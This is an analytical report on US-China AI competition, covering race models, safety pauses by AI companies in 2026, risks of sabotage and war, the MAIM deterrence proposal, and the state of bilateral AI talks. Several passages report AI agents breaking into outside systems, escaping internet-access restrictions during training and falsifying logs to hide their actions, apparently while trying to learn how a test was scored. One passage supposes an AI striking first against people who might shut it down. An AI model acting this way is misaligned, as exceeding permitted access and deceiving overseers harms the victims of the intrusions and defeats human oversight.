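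*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which the outcome depends on trust. If each company thinks its rival may be too irrational ever to stop, both can continue until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if the other did. In both models, the companies agree on how dangerous the technology is. American and Chinese developers may disagree, and the one that thinks the danger is smallest may set the pace for everyone.

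### Where the assumptions fail

The simple model assumes that every precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage, but some precautions also improve the product. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier both to control and to sell. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a reader raised a similar objection to the 2013 model, arguing that a team must be safe in some respects to be effective at all. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which customers may find out that a developer has ignored safety and refuse to buy its product, which makes carelessness less profitable.

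Customers won't reward every kind of safety, though. They notice when a coding agent deletes their files, but they can't tell whether its developer spent three months checking it for hidden goals. The trade-off between speed and safety is probably strongest for slow, expensive work on dangers that have not yet appeared, including much of the work on loss of control.

Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, or hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. Chinese companies that mostly follow the American frontier could benefit from waiting. In the 2013 model, both sides take less care as the gap between them closes, which is hard to reconcile with Xiaomeng Lu's view that Beijing took safety more seriously as Chinese models improved.

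There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

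The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that people were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was fragile, and in some cases its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included first-round choices. The players were not running AI companies, and they risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hit both sides. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness, but the researchers had not predicted any of these patterns.

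### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally promised to stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with a more flexible system of safety plans and risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

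An Anthropic executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is direct evidence that competition weakened a safety promise, since the company gave competition as a reason. It doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful in its daily work. But a promise to pause is most valuable when a company is under pressure to continue, and the new policy gives Anthropic more freedom to continue in that situation.

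Both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work later in the year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations run with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

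On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

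OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions while Chinese developers were trying to catch up and American rivals were much closer, so competition does not force companies to ignore every danger. But the pauses mostly followed accidents, when lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation also gave the companies reasons to stop. Some pauses were also brief. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. Stopping for months over a danger that has not yet caused damage is much harder for a company.

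### How much of the pressure comes from China?

American rivals probably put more direct pressure on an American developer than Chinese companies do, because they are closer behind. If a Chinese developer is six months behind the leader and has full enmity, the formula gives the leader six months for safety work. If an American rival is one month behind, the leader has that much time only if the rival's enmity is one-sixth or less. Two American companies may well mind each other's success less than the two countries do. But a company that expects the winner to take most of the market has good reason to mind, so its enmity is unlikely to be low enough to make China the tighter constraint.

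Domestic competition could be dangerous even without China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers, none of which has to be Chinese. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much compute each may use to make its AI more capable lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%.

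These numbers are weak as predictions, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that companies would race at that speed. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Requiring every company to put a quarter of its compute into safety research, up from 5%, reduces the risk only to about 54%, so in this model slowing down reduces risk far more than devoting more compute to safety research at full speed. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

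*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when more companies share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety. Its model therefore gives some support to mergers as a safety measure, although one dominant company would bring the danger of concentrated power.

Executives' remarks are consistent with domestic rivals being the main direct pressure, but they don't settle the question. The Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor mentioned "competitors", not China. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other developer joined it. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By September, Amodei was publicly calling for developers to slow down. A pause joined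 by every other developer would include Chinese companies, so these remarks don't show how much of the worry was about China.

China has a larger indirect effect, because Americans cite it when arguing against rules that could restrain all their companies at once. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, collects several examples. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2021 that China was not "stopping things because of regulation", although by 2023 China required security assessments for generative AI. A 2020 House Armed Services Committee report urged the United States to win the AI race with China.

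These quotations show how people use the argument about China, but not whether it has defeated any particular law. Some of the speakers also had a commercial reason to oppose regulation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant said that race dynamics directly increase lobbying for deregulation. That is only one participant's opinion, but it is a plausible way for the rivalry to make AI less safe. Even if China's developers are too far behind to make an American company rush, fear of China might still keep Washington from slowing all American companies down.

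Domestic competition may be just as important in China. Chinese companies would continue their price war even if an American slowdown eased some of the pressure on them to match new models.

### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, argued as early as 2018 that race rhetoric could itself be harmful. Fernández Domingos and Han cite them among writers who warn that both this rhetoric and strategic competition may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. The simple model offers one explanation. If leaders keep telling people that defeat would be a catastrophe, e rises, and a leader can take fewer safety precautions without risking defeat, even if neither country's technology has changed.

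Mateusz separates four claims that people often combine when they argue that the United States should race. The first is that AI could give one superpower decisive control over the rest of the world. The second is that it would be good for the United States to get that control first, and the third is that the country could do so soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth is that racing is still the best choice after allowing for how other countries would react. Someone can accept the first three and still think that a race would make Americans less safe, because China might respond with its own crash programme, or even attack.

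In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to make the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions. Mateusz argues that if Washington followed the advice, it could start the race the commission said it was responding to.

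Another criticism of the idea of a race, published in Lawfare, is that AI competition has no finish line. Rivals copy and distil new methods quickly, so racing ahead can speed them up too. Anthropic also dislikes the word "race", because it suggests that one side will win a final victory. It prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage, but it still wants Washington to extend the American lead, and the different wording is unlikely to make that policy less threatening to Beijing.

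So far there is little public sign that American talk has pushed China into a race for superintelligence. China's five-year plan came more than a year after the commission's recommendation and sets no date for general AI. China could be responding in secret, however. New American models with dangerous abilities may also alarm Beijing more than speeches do.

The effect is easier to see inside the United States, where executives have publicly used the threat of China to argue against regulation. At present, race talk probably does more harm by making it harder to defend a limit on all American companies than by making Chinese developers hurry. That could change if Washington actually started a Manhattan Project for AGI, because Beijing would have a large programme to respond to and a much better reason to believe that the United States meant what it said.

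## Could competition over AI lead to sabotage or war?

If Washington started a Manhattan Project for AGI, Beijing might speed up its own work and might also try to stop the American project. Its spies could steal the model, its hackers could sabotage the data centres, and in the worst case its missiles could destroy them. An American government that saw China pulling ahead would have the same options. Competition over AI could also lead to war indirectly, by confusing leaders about who is stronger, leaving them less time to think, or making them doubt their nuclear deterrents.

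### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who analysed the problem in 1978, thought new technologies made it worse when states could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. States often can't tell them apart with AI. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox so that its developers could repair them, but the same flaws would have been just as useful to an attacker.

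*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, contains opposing views on what would make the dilemma most dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames uncertainty, and compares the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks a quick and fairly open advance to AGI would be safer than a long, murky one, and hopes that AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because developers in a hurry cut corners.

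Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed, and she admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Her hope for better forecasts is also doubtful. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, points out that major crises are too rare and too varied to provide real test data. That would make it very hard to tell whether an AI's predictions about the next crisis were good or badly misleading.

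### Three risks of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three risks for a country that races to superintelligence. Its rival may overtake it, it may provoke a war, or it may lose control of what it builds.

The risk of being overtaken is a reason for the United States not to race only if American racing is what would make China race, since a country that holds back can be overtaken too. The United States would then be giving up a comfortable lead over a competitor with other priorities for a contest it could lose. Rendall and colleagues believe American racing would have this effect, and they doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

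Earlier arms races also carried the risks of war and of being overtaken, but the risk of losing control of AI is new. Rendall and colleagues consider it potentially far worse because every country could lose. They also see a possible security dilemma between people and AI. People who feared a system might want to shut it down, and a system that expected this might act first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

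The paper doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is, so it can't settle whether racing is more dangerous than holding back. It does show that extra speed might make the United States less likely to be overtaken, but would leave less time for safety work and give China more reason to fear what was coming.

### Why might a state strike first?

Some people expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. If so, a country about to fall behind would have a reason to act while it still could. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* analyses this motive using a theory Fearon published in 1995. War destroys things that both sides value, so rational states should prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. They may fight anyway if they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, or if one of them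 can't credibly promise to keep the deal.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 40 to each, so both would rather split the prize evenly. But suppose one of them will soon build superintelligence, which would raise its chance of winning to 95%. War would then be worth 85 to it, and it would have no reason to accept less than that in a deal. Its rival would get at most 15, so the rival does better to fight now. The leader would promise a permanent even split, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it had superintelligence.

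Nuclear weapons change the result. If each side would lose 90 in a war, fighting now is worth −40 to the rival, which is worse than getting nothing. Sabotage might still be attractive. A cyberattack that kept the two states level but reduced the rival's payoff by 5 would leave the rival with 45. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that fear of falling behind is more likely to lead to sabotage than to deliberate war, provided the victim doesn't escalate.

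A government might still choose war if it thought losing the race would be as bad as a nuclear attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore begins with the question of whether China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. There is little sign that China's leaders believed this in 2026, when their plans treated general AI as something to explore.

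Rendall and colleagues add that officials who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and that they would be reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed country over activity that looked harmless. This could change if an AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, adds that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them. China would then want to spy on American developers, but it would gain little by destroying the models it hoped to copy.

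### Could they misjudge who is stronger?

Counting can't settle an argument about AI the way it could settle American fears about Soviet missiles in 1961. Even testers who can use the models disagree by several months about how far China lags behind the United States. Military planners have to guess at the abilities of models they have never seen, and at how well an opponent has built those models into its forces.

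Both governments might therefore go into a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could add to the danger, because a country might not know that an opponent had already compromised its systems. Fearon thinks the same problem could also discourage conflict, because commanders on both sides will be less willing to start anything complicated if they suspect that their equipment might fail when they need it. He expects this to be a mild force for peace at best, and only if the two sides are about equally vulnerable. It would be dangerous if one side was confident that it had found every intruder in its own systems and still had access to the other's.

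### Faster military decisions

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real, and he correctly judged it a false alarm. The World Economic Forum (2018) recalled the incident when it described a RAND study of how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. Military AI could give officers in that position even less time if it speeds up attacks or if commanders rely on it more to detect them.

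Several governments, including those of the United States and China, have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, especially a power that was losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the leadership.

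Such a promise also doesn't cover everything leaders rely on when they decide. A president might keep sole authority over a launch but depend on an AI system to sort incoming data and judge the enemy's intentions. That system could miss something a person would notice, or an opponent could feed it misleading data. This seems a more likely problem than an AI launching missiles on its own. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that films and television have often used that plot, and that much grant money has gone into studying the real risk.

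### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discuss three ways AI might take that ability away. It might find all of an opponent's weapons so that an attacker could destroy them at once, it might disable the networks that carry launch orders, or it might greatly improve missile defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines sensors finding the weapons and billions of tiny drones disabling them. LawAI, a legal research group, is unsure whether he is right, but says that if he is, the first country with such an AI would soon be the only nuclear power and could annex territory or demand tribute. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also says it is possible that superintelligence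 would produce a "wonder weapon".

Fearon is sceptical about all three routes, even for superintelligence. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment, and thousands of devices would have to work as planned. Nobody could rehearse the attack under realistic conditions, so no AI could give a leader a reliable estimate of its chance of success. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks and choose routes by tossing a coin. No AI, however intelligent, could predict the toss without information it had no way to get.

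Missile defence also can't stop a bomb that arrives by other means. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Fearon sees no reason why a determined state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made it possible to track submarines at sea, countries could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow.

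If Fearon is right, reaching AGI first is worth much less than advocates of racing or striking first believe. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons already deter much richer countries from invading. Nuclear weapons would also deter a country whose economy had grown enormously with AGI. Fearon worries more that AI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

Rendall and colleagues object that people who try to work out the limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Fearon's essay answers this kind of objection by arguing that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy would offer much protection, and racing for such power would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with it. Fearon's argument is stronger for the next decade, because many of his countermeasures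 use existing technology, while a disarming attack would require a vast amount of new hardware, however clever its designer.

Fearon's argument is less reassuring about the period when countries are still adapting. A country that thought its deterrent was becoming vulnerable might build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner, and either step would alarm its rival. In a serious crisis, each side might then fear that the other was about to strike. Fearon considers this a more likely route to nuclear war than a planned surprise attack. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a mistaken belief that a deterrent is failing could also be dangerous.

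### Taiwan

The United States and China could fight over Taiwan even if AI didn't exist. Beijing claims the island, and Washington sells it weapons. AI makes Taiwan more important to both countries because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's best. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

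American export controls may raise the risk of a war over Taiwan, because they remove one of China's reasons for restraint. If a war shut Taiwan's chip factories, American developers would lose their main source of new chips, while Chinese developers would lose less because they can legally buy so few. Licences to sell H200 chips to China have the opposite effect, since they give Chinese companies more to lose. Neither effect is likely to decide whether China attacks, because a war would do enormous damage to China's trade and Chinese manufacturers use many other Taiwanese chips.

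A blockade of Taiwan would also slow American AI only gradually, because data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. It would do little to stop a project that was weeks from superintelligence. It would do more damage in a competition that lasted for years, because the supply of new chips would then affect who led.

AI could also change the course of a war over Taiwan. American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable them at the start of an invasion. Overall, though, he expects AI to help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance, and an invasion fleet crossing the strait would be very exposed.

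### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage could be stabilizing (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They expect that any great power would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to gain permanent dominance. If every power knows this, none can count on a bid for dominance succeeding, so each has a reason not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in retaliation. The resemblance is loose, since a state would carry out a MAIM attack to stop a project rather than to retaliate for an earlier attack.

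States would escalate in steps, starting by spying on a rival's project. They might then secretly sabotage the project to slow it down or make it fail. The next steps would be open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that a rival would be more likely to treat a small attack as a warning than as the start of a war.

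For MAIM to work, governments must be able to detect a dangerous project in time, know which activities will provoke an attack, and do lasting damage.

Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and the heat they give off, but it is much harder to know what the computers inside are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the deterrence proposal underestimates how hard it would be for countries to follow each other's progress. A better training method, for example, might not need any new buildings that rivals could spot. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, adds that AI might improve itself so quickly that rivals would have only days or weeks to react.

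Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies already have every reason to spy on foreign developers. Months might be enough for a government with a source inside the company, but one with only satellite pictures might learn of the danger too late or attack a harmless project.

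Their clearest red line is AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. A developer would probably approach it one task at a time, and outsiders would struggle to tell when people had stopped doing anything important. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a grid failure, while only a few employees might know that a company had fully automated its research.

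Mueller agrees that vagueness has advantages, since an opponent who knows exactly where a line is can safely go right up to it. But he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats in the past decade. A vague threat from a government with that record may not deter a rival that believes it is close to superintelligence.

The condition that sabotage must do lasting damage may also not be met. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues observe that a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or carries on and is sabotaged, so the threat provides little reason to stop. Sabotage may not even destroy the project, since the developer might have copies of its model elsewhere and would still know how it built the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not to halt it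 permanently.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined country might keep going, but they say the threat would still make it spend money on protection and encourage it to use less alarming methods. They hope to gain some years for governments to build a more stable arrangement with ways to check each other. This aim is more modest than the scheme's name suggests, but even a two-year delay would be valuable if governments used it well.

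MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to avoid protective measures that others might see as a drastic escalation. But many defences against sabotage also prevent theft, and the United States has good reasons to stop China or a terrorist group from stealing its most powerful models.

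American companies are ahead, so an American project is the most likely to provoke sabotage. Washington would have to tolerate Chinese attacks on American data centres for the sake of stability, and it is hard to imagine any president doing that. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe the bid for dominance, and that stopping it would be self-defence. They compare such sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and expect governments to become more accepting of it as they understand what superintelligence could do. But the comparison weakens their case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

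Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, add that the victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whoever carries it out. That may be true before an attack, but afterwards a government that didn't know who was responsible might retaliate against the wrong country.

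The best reply to all these critics is that frightened governments may sabotage each other's AI projects with or without MAIM, and that they would be less likely to start a war by mistake if they had discussed their limits beforehand. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction of what governments might do than as a way of keeping the peace. If governments adopted it, they would have to treat any unexplained intrusion into an AI company as a possible first move.

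### When an accident looks like an attack

Two incidents in 2026 show how such an intrusion could happen without any government ordering it. Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a research organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

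If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese investigators would have found altered records and hundreds of programs working together, all running on American models. They would have had good reason to suspect the US government, which hides its tracks when it spies. The explanation that the agents were trying to understand a test score would have sounded like a poor excuse. Xiao Qian warned of a similar danger, that officials might mistake an AI malfunction for an attack.

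The actual incidents did not cause a crisis between the United States and China, but they were a weak test of whether one could. One victim was an American company and the other was the government of an American ally, so both had reason to believe that the US government was not responsible. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, because leaders still have to decide to fight. An accidental intrusion is therefore unlikely to start a war in a calm period. It is more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack and have little time to decide how to respond.

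A quick explanation from Washington could help, and the two governments have agreed to set up an incident channel for this purpose. But officials can't use it to share information that nobody has yet. If Beijing had asked about the Hugging Face attack on 17 July, American officials could not have said whose agents were responsible, because OpenAI did not know either.

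## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI so far?

By the end of November 2026, the two governments had agreed on little about AI, and on nothing that limits what either country may build. They had said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI, and agreed in principle to warn each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says their presidents also agreed at a meeting to keep people involved in major military decisions, but Chinese state media did not mention this in their account of the meeting.

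### Talks under Biden

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials first met for these talks in May 2024, for one day in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

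Biden and Xi themselves got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report from May 2026.

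The two governments' separate talks on nuclear weapons had already stopped. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, the same month as the Woodside summit. China chose not to continue because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. The AI talks could also end over a dispute unrelated to AI.

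### Beijing in May

Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. During the trip, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said the two countries should improve the governance of AI for the "common welfare of the international community".

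These are different purposes. Bessent's would be hard to achieve unless Chinese companies changed what they publish, because a terrorist group can download an open-weight model as easily as a university can. Guo's wording does not commit China to anything specific.

Relations were also strained. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the governments might get on better if they discussed chip exports separately. He thought they could begin by comparing how they handle AI's effects on society, such as on jobs for young people.

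### New York and Washington in September

The first talks on AI under Trump took place in New York on 20 September. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, mainly to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, describes the September talks as the first round of the AI dialogue, with He and Bessent as joint chairs. It adds that officials were preparing the next round through the same channels they use for trade.

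Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Putting economic officials in charge has some advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and can take a problem straight to their presidents. But neither man's main job is testing AI models or managing a military crisis, so the dialogue will depend on how many specialists they bring. It may also depend on trade relations. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the officials running the AI talks would have to deal with that too.

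Xi arrived at the White House four days after the New York meeting. He called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This reverses the usual American argument against regulation, which is that China would refuse to hold back. But Xi was calling for safeguards in general, which was much easier for him than a specific limit on Chinese models would have been.

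The White House published the results late on 25 September. They included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments announced the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

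Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks these modest results may be close to the most that relations allow. According to VOA, he says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. His argument would support the view that a larger American lead would make China more willing to talk, but it doesn't explain why Xi was the one asking for safeguards in September.

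### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences.

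Of these aims, the exchange on testing is the most useful for safety, and it is more specific than anything the presidents have announced. It could also begin without a treaty. Each government could describe how it tests AI models for dangerous abilities without revealing what it found in any particular one.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Most of what Washington has said about the meeting's discussion of AI comes from remarks made the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, covers Bessent's interview with CNBC. At the White House, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The best available Chinese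 account is in Global Times (2026), a state newspaper citing the official news agency Xinhua.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Military decisions | No major operation without a person involved | Not mentioned |
| Wider aim | "Joint guardrails", with no details | Closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control" |
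| Chip controls | Separate from the military agreement | Not mentioned as a subject of the meeting |

Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the military agreement unclear. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which might not cover that case. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by AI is involved in the decision but has little control over it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar story, notes in its headline that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

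Xi's phrase is broader and vaguer. AI that remains under human control could mean AI that its developers can switch off, that doesn't launch weapons by itself, or that obeys the Communist Party. Chinese officials have used "controllable" in more than one of these senses. Global Times also reports that Xi called for such control, not that the two presidents agreed on it, as Bessent says they did on the military promise.

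Bessent could be right despite China's silence, since governments choose what to report from a meeting and Beijing may not want to discuss its armed forces in public. But the two governments have published no matching language on military AI, though they can produce it when they want to. After the Beijing summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that the two governments should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Xi used nearly the same phrase in Shenzhen.

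Washington and Beijing also use different names for the technology, which is another reason for caution. In September the White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and Trump said in November that Xi liked the term. China's government kept saying "artificial intelligence", as did *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin on what the talks should cover next. The difference would matter more in a written agreement than in conversation, because the agreement would have to define the systems it covered. It also suggests that a White House statement about what both sides have agreed may describe American hopes as well as Chinese commitments.

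For now, the military agreement Bessent described is best treated as an American report of a private conversation, and the guardrails as an intention. Trump's announcement was still a change from September, when he had resisted guardrails, but diplomacy may not be the only reason he changed his position. KJZZ reported that a growing number of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

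### The nuclear statement with Russia

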